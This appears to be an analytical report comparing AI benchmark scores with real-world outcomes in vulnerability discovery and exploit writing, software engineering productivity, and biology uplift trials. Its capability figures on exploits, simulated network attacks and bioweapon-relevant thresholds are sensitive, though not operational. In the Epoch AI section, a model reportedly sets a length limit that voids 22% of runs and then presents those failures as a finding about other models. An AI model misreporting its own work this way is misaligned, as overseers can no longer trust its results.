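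Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos Preview's 181 exploits with Opus 4.6's two from the informal attempts, which suggests a ninetyfold rise. That comparison is unreliable because the informal attempts had no fixed number of trials. In the formal test, Opus 4.6 succeeded to any degree in only 38 trials, so Mythos Preview produced at least 4.8 times as many full exploits. The true ratio is probably much higher, because Anthropic says Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the bugs, and that one unreliably, while Mythos Preview could exploit four.

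The 250 trials were also far from independent. Anthropic started each one from a particular crash category, yet nearly every successful run ended up using the same two bugs. Anthropic then repeated the test without them, with these results:

| Model | Any success, all bugs | Any success, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 85.2% |

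Mythos Preview's overall rate hardly changed, but its rate of full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, nearly tripled its score and overtook Opus 4.6. Anthropic read a few transcripts and guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as promising but failed to exploit them, and that it did better once it had to explore other bugs.

Removing two bugs therefore cut one headline score by a factor of sixteen and reversed the order of two models. The 72.4% mostly reflects two flaws in one version of one browser. The rate of any success is a more robust measure, and it was 5.5 times as high for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6 in the first version of the test and 11 times as high in the second. Both ratios are within the range of the changes in Firefox bug fixes, but those fixes depended on finding bugs, which this test supplies.

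### OSS-Fuzz: finding flaws with the harness held fixed

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is closer to what Mozilla did, because the model has to find the flaw itself. Carlini and colleagues describe one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where testing software can feed data into a program) across about a thousand open-source repositories. They grade the worst crash from each attempt on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

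Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all in fully patched software. The increase at tiers 1 and 2 is about 2.2-fold if the older models' counts for those tiers are separate, and up to fourfold if their tier 1 count includes the tier 2 cases. The increase looks modest as a share of all entry points, from at most 4% to 8.5%.

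The low tiers probably give the best published estimate of how much the new model itself added to discovery, since Anthropic kept the task and the number of attempts the same. If the model also multiplied discoveries in Firefox by 2.2 to 4, going from 22 bugs to 271 would require another factor of about three to six from Mozilla's harness, a longer search or more spending. This calculation is rough because a single attempt per entry point differs from a search with many runs per file, and Firefox is not a typical OSS-Fuzz project. But the range also fits the lower bound of about 2.7 for the change in Firefox bugs found per week.

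The improvement in the top tier can't be expressed as a ratio, because the older models scored zero there. A forecaster who saw those zeros in February would have known that scores could rise enormously, but not whether the next model would score zero, ten or a thousand. Outsiders could not see even the zeros, because Anthropic had left OSS-Fuzz out of the cyber results in the February card, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as a test the company runs regularly.

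### Expert tasks and simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview before its release and published the results after the announcement in April. Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges at the second-lowest of four difficulty levels, which UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* describes as broadly comparable to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. At the highest level, where no model could complete any task before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

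AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long chain of steps to reach a goal. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, finished 16. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is therefore 38% if a forecaster counts steps, or from zero to three if the forecaster counts completed attacks.

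The model failed on AISI's other range, an industrial site called "Cooling Tower". It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Both ranges are easier than real networks in that they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and found that performance was still rising at the limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might have got further.

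A month later, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did much better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI's set of separate tasks was also becoming too easy to measure the model's limits. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

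The ranges had more headroom than Cybench and were less private than OSS-Fuzz. AISI had published a paper on them, and Epoch AI took its range scores for models up to Opus 4.6 from that paper. A forecaster with those scores would have known that the best model completed about 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. But the forecaster couldn't have converted that into a number of Firefox bugs, and finding unknown flaws in source code is only a small part of what the ranges test.

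### Did outcomes follow scores in later versions?

One pair of models can't show whether a test predicts outcomes. Later releases give several more pairs, although none is a clean experiment.

#### Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 the week after it announced Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, slightly below the revised 73.8% for Opus 4.6. A version with no gain in score and no sudden rise in bug fixes would be a useful control for testing whether scores track outcomes. Opus 4.7 is consistent with that idea but is a very weak test of it. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had deliberately scaled back the model's cyber abilities, and Anthropic used the release to try out new safeguards on a model less capable than Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview in the same weeks, so the effect of Opus 4.7 can't be isolated in the public vulnerability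 counts.

#### GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

GPT-5.4 never completed The Last Ones, but GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first Mythos Preview snapshot that AISI tested. GPT-5.5 also solved five of the six longest separate tasks on every attempt. If these tests predicted domain impact, GPT-5.5 should have caused its own jump.

According to Epoch AI, sceptics argued that people had exaggerated the danger of Mythos, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. But the absence of a catastrophe is a poor measure of impact, because defenders can fix hundreds of bugs without anyone noticing an attack. The published vulnerability counts don't separate GPT-5.5's contribution from that of other models. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was also much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

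#### Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and 5.1

By June, Anthropic had stopped running Cybench and had rebuilt its OSS-Fuzz evaluation around about 830 entry points for which a crashing input is known to exist. This change raised the share of entry points at which Mythos Preview crashed the software from under 10% in the April version to 76.7%. The figures below, from the cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, are therefore comparable with each other but not with the April results.

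| Model (2026) | OSS-Fuzz: any crash | OSS-Fuzz: top tier | Firefox 147: full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | 61.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 (July) | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in most tests. Its CyberGym score rose from 83.1% to 83.8%, and AISI told Anthropic that the two models performed similarly. Both completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Neither could finish a new range called "Doing Life", which adds basic defences such as antivirus software. The clearest gains were in writing exploits for Firefox 147 and on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack scenarios. Epoch AI lists CyScenarioBench scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

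These scores gave no reason to expect another jump in discovery, yet the monthly count of new CVEs rose by more than half between June and August. Part of the rise was surely a backlog of earlier discoveries published only then, and wider access may explain another part. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, blocked searches for vulnerabilities. In July, Anthropic released Opus 5 and let every customer use it to look for flaws in source code. In OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 crashed about as many targets as Mythos 5, although it was much worse at turning crashes into exploits. This was the first time Anthropic's ordinary customers could search for vulnerabilities with a model as good at finding them as the Mythos models. Other developers also released capable models in this period, so the timing only suggests a link to Opus 5. But a forecaster who tracked only the best available score would have missed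 the wider access.

Mythos 5.1, released in September, was again better at writing exploits but not at finding flaws. The last three models in the table score within 1.3 points of each other on crashes, either because they are equally good at finding flaws or because the test is near its practical ceiling. Anthropic retired CyberGym, which it considered saturated. The Firefox exploit test, at 98.0%, has almost no headroom left about five months after its publication in April.

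#### The models of autumn

In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to Mythos 5.1 and the newer Opus 5.5 for qualifying security professionals. The CVE counts were still rising that autumn, but access was also widening, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better models.

The opposite problem can occur within a single project. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox vulnerabilities in November, less than a third of Mythos Preview's total. The newer model wasn't necessarily worse, since OpenAI may have searched less and earlier searches had left fewer bugs to find. But even if it was better, a forecaster who therefore expected it to find more vulnerabilities would have been wrong.

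### Which tests moved, and who had them in March

The table sorts the tests by how far they separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, using the scores published in April 2026.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Change | Available before 7 April? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 1.00 | 1.00 | none | yes, to everyone |
| CyberGym | 0.67 | 0.83 | 16 points (9 after revision) | yes, to everyone |
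| The Last Ones, average steps | 16 | 22 | 1.4-fold | test at AISI |
| OSS-Fuzz, tiers 1 and 2 | about 150–275 | 595 | 2.2-fold to 4-fold | test inside Anthropic |
| Firefox 147, any success | 15.2% | 84.0% | 5.5-fold | no, or only inside Anthropic |
| The Last Ones, completed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | from zero | test at AISI |
| OSS-Fuzz, tier 5 | 0 | 10 | from zero | test inside Anthropic |

The public benchmarks stayed flat or changed modestly. The tests that changed as much as the Firefox outcomes were private, or became formal evaluations only after Opus 4.6 was out. ExploitBench, which also shows a large gap, came even later. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) discussed Anthropic's exploit evaluations in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* on 22 May, more than six weeks after the announcement.

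The size of a change can also mislead when the test measures the wrong skill. The most dramatic results, on Firefox 147 and the top tier of OSS-Fuzz, concern exploits, but the real-world increase in Firefox was in the number of bugs that people found and fixed. Exploit skill may have helped indirectly, since a model that can prove a bug is real saves its reviewers time. Of the tests in the table, only OSS-Fuzz's low tiers directly measured the discovery of unknown flaws, and results there rose by less than most of the Firefox ratios.

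In March 2026, Anthropic's staff could run all of its private tests on an early Mythos Preview. Outsiders had a Cybench score at the ceiling, a CyberGym score that had risen 16 points from one version to the next, and Anthropic's warning that its tests had stopped being informative. The warning was the most useful of the three, but forecasters could only have responded by widening their range of possible outcomes, because they couldn't tell from the public scores whether real-world impact would grow by a factor of two or ten.

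## What coding benchmarks said, and what happened to software work

In early 2026, outsiders knew far more about the models' coding ability than about their ability to find vulnerabilities. Developers publish coding scores with almost every release, and several research groups have measured how AI affects real software work. If outsiders can use public benchmarks to predict a jump in any field, that field is most likely coding.

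### Three versions, four tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model receives the problem report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader checks that the tests for the problem pass and that the patch breaks nothing else. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks are flawed, which would put the practical ceiling at about 90 to 95%. SWE-bench Pro has the same format but harder problems, which need larger changes across several files.

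Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks on a command line, the text interface programmers use to run and configure software. In Anthropic's own test, the model must make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make that code four times faster.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 80.8% | 93.9% |
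| SWE-bench Pro | – | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.8% | 65.4% | 82.0% |
| Training code, average speed-up | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |

Opus 4.6 scored 5.6 points higher than Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench and doubled the speed-up on the training code, but a forecaster in February 2026 who looked only at SWE-bench Verified would have concluded that it was no better at coding. SWE-bench Verified had largely stopped distinguishing between the best models. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly abandoned it as a measure of frontier coding that month because of contamination and faulty test design.

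Changing the prompt, effort setting or test harness can also change a model's score by a few points, as a new version might. Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified to 81.4% by telling it to use its tools more and write its own tests first. On Terminal-Bench, the same model scored 55.1% at its lowest effort setting and 65.4% at its highest. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% in the standard harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own. Both gaps are wider than the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

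Changing the harness can even improve results more than switching to a new model. On another of Anthropic's optimisation tasks, Opus 4.6 reached a best speed-up of 190 times in the standard harness and 427 times in an experimental one. Mythos Preview reached 399 times in the standard harness.

Mythos Preview's coding scores broke clearly from the recent pattern. It gained 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the previous version had gained nothing, and its gain on Terminal-Bench was three times the previous version's. On CyberGym, however, the two versions gained the same amount. The public coding benchmarks therefore showed that this model was unusual, but only once Anthropic published its scores in April, because earlier models' scores had not indicated it.

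Anthropic let its partners use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, so its effect on ordinary programming was visible mainly inside Anthropic. Anyone who forecast a jump in software work at the time would have had almost nothing to check the forecast against.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

SWE-bench leaves out review by a project's maintainers, a step that decides whether a patch is any use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) added that step. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure.

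Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on the models' abilities. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

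The study suggests that the gap between passing tests and passing review changes from one version to the next, which would mean forecasters can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the number that maintainers would accept hardly changed, because many of the newly passing patches fell short on code quality. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the number passing rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality. Opus 4 therefore seems to have brought a smaller gain in usable work than Sonnet 4.5, despite its larger rise in score. The samples are small, but they show how an improvement that matters to users can barely change a benchmark score.

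METR also found, on much weaker evidence, that approval rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

### Developers with and without AI

Randomised trials come closer to real work than benchmarks do. METR ran its first from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had sped them up, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points. The tools slowed them down even though the best models of the time already solved 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

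That result is now out of date, but it has become hard to replace. METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In both returning and new developers, the estimated effect of AI was a cut in time per task, but the interval included no effect. The estimated cut was 18% for the ten returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the 47 newcomers (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

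METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably drove others away. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate.

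In early 2025, developers agreed to work without AI half the time, but within a year many refused. The refusals are useful evidence that developers had become much more attached to the tools, although the trial could not establish how much faster they had become.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but depend on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported finishing tasks three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that isn't essential.

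Even the lower figures may be too high. METR reviewed seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### How much of the code AI writes

The share of code that AI writes has risen much faster than any measured gain in productivity. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code. By May 2026 the share was above 80%. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures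 the number of lines, not their quality.

The number of lines of code per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting snippets for people to paste. It rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. The 2025 increase came at least as much from a new way of using models as from a better model.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed without the user correcting the model. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The size of the rise is uncertain because a Claude model judges whether sessions succeed, and staff may bring different tasks to newer models. But the measure covers real work, and few benchmarks changed as much over the same months.

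The increase extends well beyond one company. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the average weekly rate for 2025. This would count as a tenfold jump if it had come from one model version, but it built up while several companies released many models. Commits are also an imprecise measure of work, because an agent can save its work in many small steps.

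Large rewrites are better evidence of what a single project can now do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, describes porting about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's backing, and estimated that the AI bill was about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

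A forecaster could not have predicted from any SWE-bench Verified score when large code ports would become practical. In the sample that METR's maintainers reviewed, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. In a port of half a million lines, the model must stay consistent across thousands of files, and people must organise the checking.

The two rewrites are still a favourable sample. Each started from a working program, so the engineers could compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's, which isn't possible when nobody has yet decided what the software should do. People also tend to write up the rewrites that work. GitHub's saving depends on an engineer's guess about a project that never took place.

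### From faster staff to faster progress

AI companies are a good place to look for a large effect because their staff get the newest models first. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without any AI. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

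The poll compared Mythos Preview with no AI, so it does not show how much the model added to what Opus 4.6 already provided. Two smaller surveys give a rough comparison between the versions, and they show little difference on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. None of 16 Anthropic employees thought Opus 4.6 could. For Mythos Preview, one of 18 thought so, and four more gave it an even chance with three months of work on its harness.

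Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain would speed up its overall research progress by less than a factor of two. Progress depends not only on staff output but also on having enough computing power to test ideas at scale. The company estimated that doubling its overall progress through staff output would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it saw.

Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to staff output raised to a fixed power e. If doubling progress takes a fortyfold uplift in output, then 40^e = 2, so e is about 0.19. A fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. Anthropic gives no such figure, and the power need not be constant, but under this simple model staff could find a tool transformative while the company moved only about 30% faster.

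In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When the company looked into each claim, it found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than staff had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Human review also became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

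According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind also reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Anthropic had likewise attributed Mythos Preview's above-trend gain to human research done without much help from AI.

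The News International reported a different view in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured series, while his remark came without figures. Both could be true if the effect is recent. The lab released four models in seven weeks that autumn, which would fit that, but faster releases can also mean smaller steps between versions.

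### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has tested the models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

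*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that 65% is still a failed task, since a manager would have sent back every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

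In the second round, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tied on Epoch AI's capability index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained nothing on this work between versions while Anthropic's gained 17 points, although both had risen on the index. With so few tasks, a couple of unusual results could explain part of the difference.

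Other tests suggest that the pattern is real for coding. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) likewise ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields but found it poor at software engineering. A forecaster interested in software should start from coding scores, since strong mathematics results can raise a model's score on a general index even if the model is no more useful to programmers.

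### Jumps, or steady growth with sudden adoption?

The best evidence for real jumps in coding ability comes from comparisons between neighbouring versions. Mythos Preview's benchmark scores are one example, and results on the Remote Labor Index are another. The index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project well enough for a paying client to accept. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, though Anthropic released them only weeks apart. The projects include architecture, video and audio as well as web apps and data analysis, so the near-doubling isn't specific to programming. An agent that fails about five projects in six is also unlikely to transform the freelance market immediately.

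The evidence for steady growth covers longer periods. On Anthropic's training-code test, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 16.5, 34 and 52 times with later models. No single version accounts for most of this increase, which took less than a year, and Mythos Preview's step was proportionally smaller than the one before. METR's survey respondents also reported a gradual rise. They put the gain in the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times a year later.

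Steady improvement can still cause sudden changes in use, because people hand over a task only once the result is good enough to accept. For example, Epoch AI had planned to include making basic charts in its test, but removed the task when Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its own work. A small improvement in the model could have been enough to cause that change.

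The same mechanism fits most of what happened in software. Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from almost nothing to over 80% in 15 months, and developers went from tolerating work without AI to refusing it. Over the same period, productivity estimates rose much less. So steady growth with sudden adoption better explains the outcomes so far, even though some versions improved abruptly on tests. For a forecaster, the date when reviewers start to accept most of a model's work on a given task matters more than the model's next benchmark score. The merge study and Epoch AI's test both measure how far away that date is.

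The available records are too coarse to rule out a jump from one version. Anthropic publishes code per engineer by quarter, and its staff received both Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview in the first quarter of 2026. Weekly figures, broken down by the model that wrote the code, would show whether output jumped when staff first got Mythos Preview on 24 February or had already been climbing at the same rate.

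## What biology evaluations said, and why outcomes are hard to observe

Forecasters can compare test scores with outcomes in security, where teams count the bugs they fix, and in software, where companies count the code they merge. Biology has many tests but few observable outcomes, and different tests can rank two model versions differently. In February 2026, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date, but experts who used it to write a difficult virology protocol scored lower than an earlier group had with Opus 4.5.

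### From knowledge questions to trials with people

The quickest biology tests to run are sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has questions on practical problems in virology, often with images. In its hardest format, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. LAB-Bench covers biology research more widely, including interpreting figures in scientific papers.

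In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). On the hardest format of the Virology Capabilities Test, experts average 22.1%, while Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%.

Longer tests ask the model to complete a whole design task with software tools. Uplift trials compare people who use the model with a control group that has only the internet. Most of these trials end with a written plan. In a few, participants do the work in a laboratory, which is the closest any of these tests comes to a real outcome.

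Anthropic published results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on most of these kinds of test:

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | 0.524 | 0.603 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.477 | 0.483 |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | 0.845 | 0.79 |
| Long virology task 2, best of five attempts | 0.912 | 0.90 |
| Experts' protocols, average score | 0.61 | 0.52 |
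| Experts' protocols, critical failures out of 18 | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Taken alone, the creative biology questions suggested that Opus 4.6 would help experts more. The Virology Capabilities Test gave no reason to expect a change, and the first long task pointed to a slight decline.

The decline in the protocol trial may have occurred because experts had less time, with four days for Opus 4.5 but only three for Opus 4.6. An earlier group had two days with Opus 4 and scored 0.50, so groups with more time scored higher across all three rounds. In a separate trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology spent up to 20 hours designing new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without, and Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

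Expert reviewers gave another reason why a higher-scoring model might not help specialists much. More than a dozen of them found Opus 4.6 useful for summarising literature and generating ideas quickly. But it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence, so experts still had to tell them apart.

### What a threshold can tell a forecaster

Anthropic runs these tests mainly to decide which safeguards a model needs. Its lower threshold for biological and similar weapons is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, and its higher threshold is the ability to substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. Most of the tests can only rule out an ability. A model that does badly probably lacks the ability, but doing well doesn't show that a model has it.

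By February 2026, the automated tests for the higher threshold mostly could no longer show that a model was below it. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the minimum mark on all six of Anthropic's short computational biology tasks. The company therefore relied mostly on uplift trials and expert reviewers, and judged that the model was still below the higher threshold. It also warned that "the margin for future rule-outs is narrowing".

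Forecasters who track that margin need to check whether the threshold has moved. In earlier rounds of the protocol trial, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important signal. After further analysis and talks with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered closer to the obstacles people would meet when carrying out a complex protocol. For the group with Opus 4.5, this more than tripled the apparent safety margin, from about one failure to nearly four, although the model hadn't changed.

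A developer's decision to add safeguards is also weak evidence of real-world impact. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The companies had not measured any increase in harm.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 gave novices many of the same mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) describes a trial that used computer-based problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) describes a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site.

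| | Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Success with AI | about 17% of answers correct | 5.2% completed the core tasks |
| Success without AI | about 5% of answers correct | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Estimated effect (95% interval) | odds 4.16 times as high (2.63–6.87) | success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24–2.62) |

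On the computer tasks, novices with AI help outscored experts. They scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts without AI. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, but the share of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.4. Ten people without science backgrounds did all the question-based tests, so the result depends heavily on a small group.

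The models often did better alone than with a novice. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. If people can't tell when to trust a model, a new version could therefore score higher on the benchmark without helping them more. AI help made no clear difference on a long virology task for which every participant received the key paper. That result is less certain because models refused some requests and part of the instructions was missing, but it suggests that much of the help consisted of finding the right source.

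Participants in Active Site's trial had to do physical work that modelled parts of producing a virus. They had almost no laboratory experience and received only safety training and a brief course in using AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the results are consistent with AI either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

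Less strict measures favoured AI. The AI group had a 68.8% success rate at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% for the control group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Active Site tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is a modest benefit, far smaller than the benefit on computer tasks.

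### Was it the hands or the advice?

A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and that a text-based model can't easily pass on. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation. People who used AI more also did no better at growing cells.

However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) that bad advice was part of the problem. Their team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the core tasks. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 29 of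 them used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to start correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well despite poor advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it shows how a new model version could double success on a physical task without improving anyone's hand skills.

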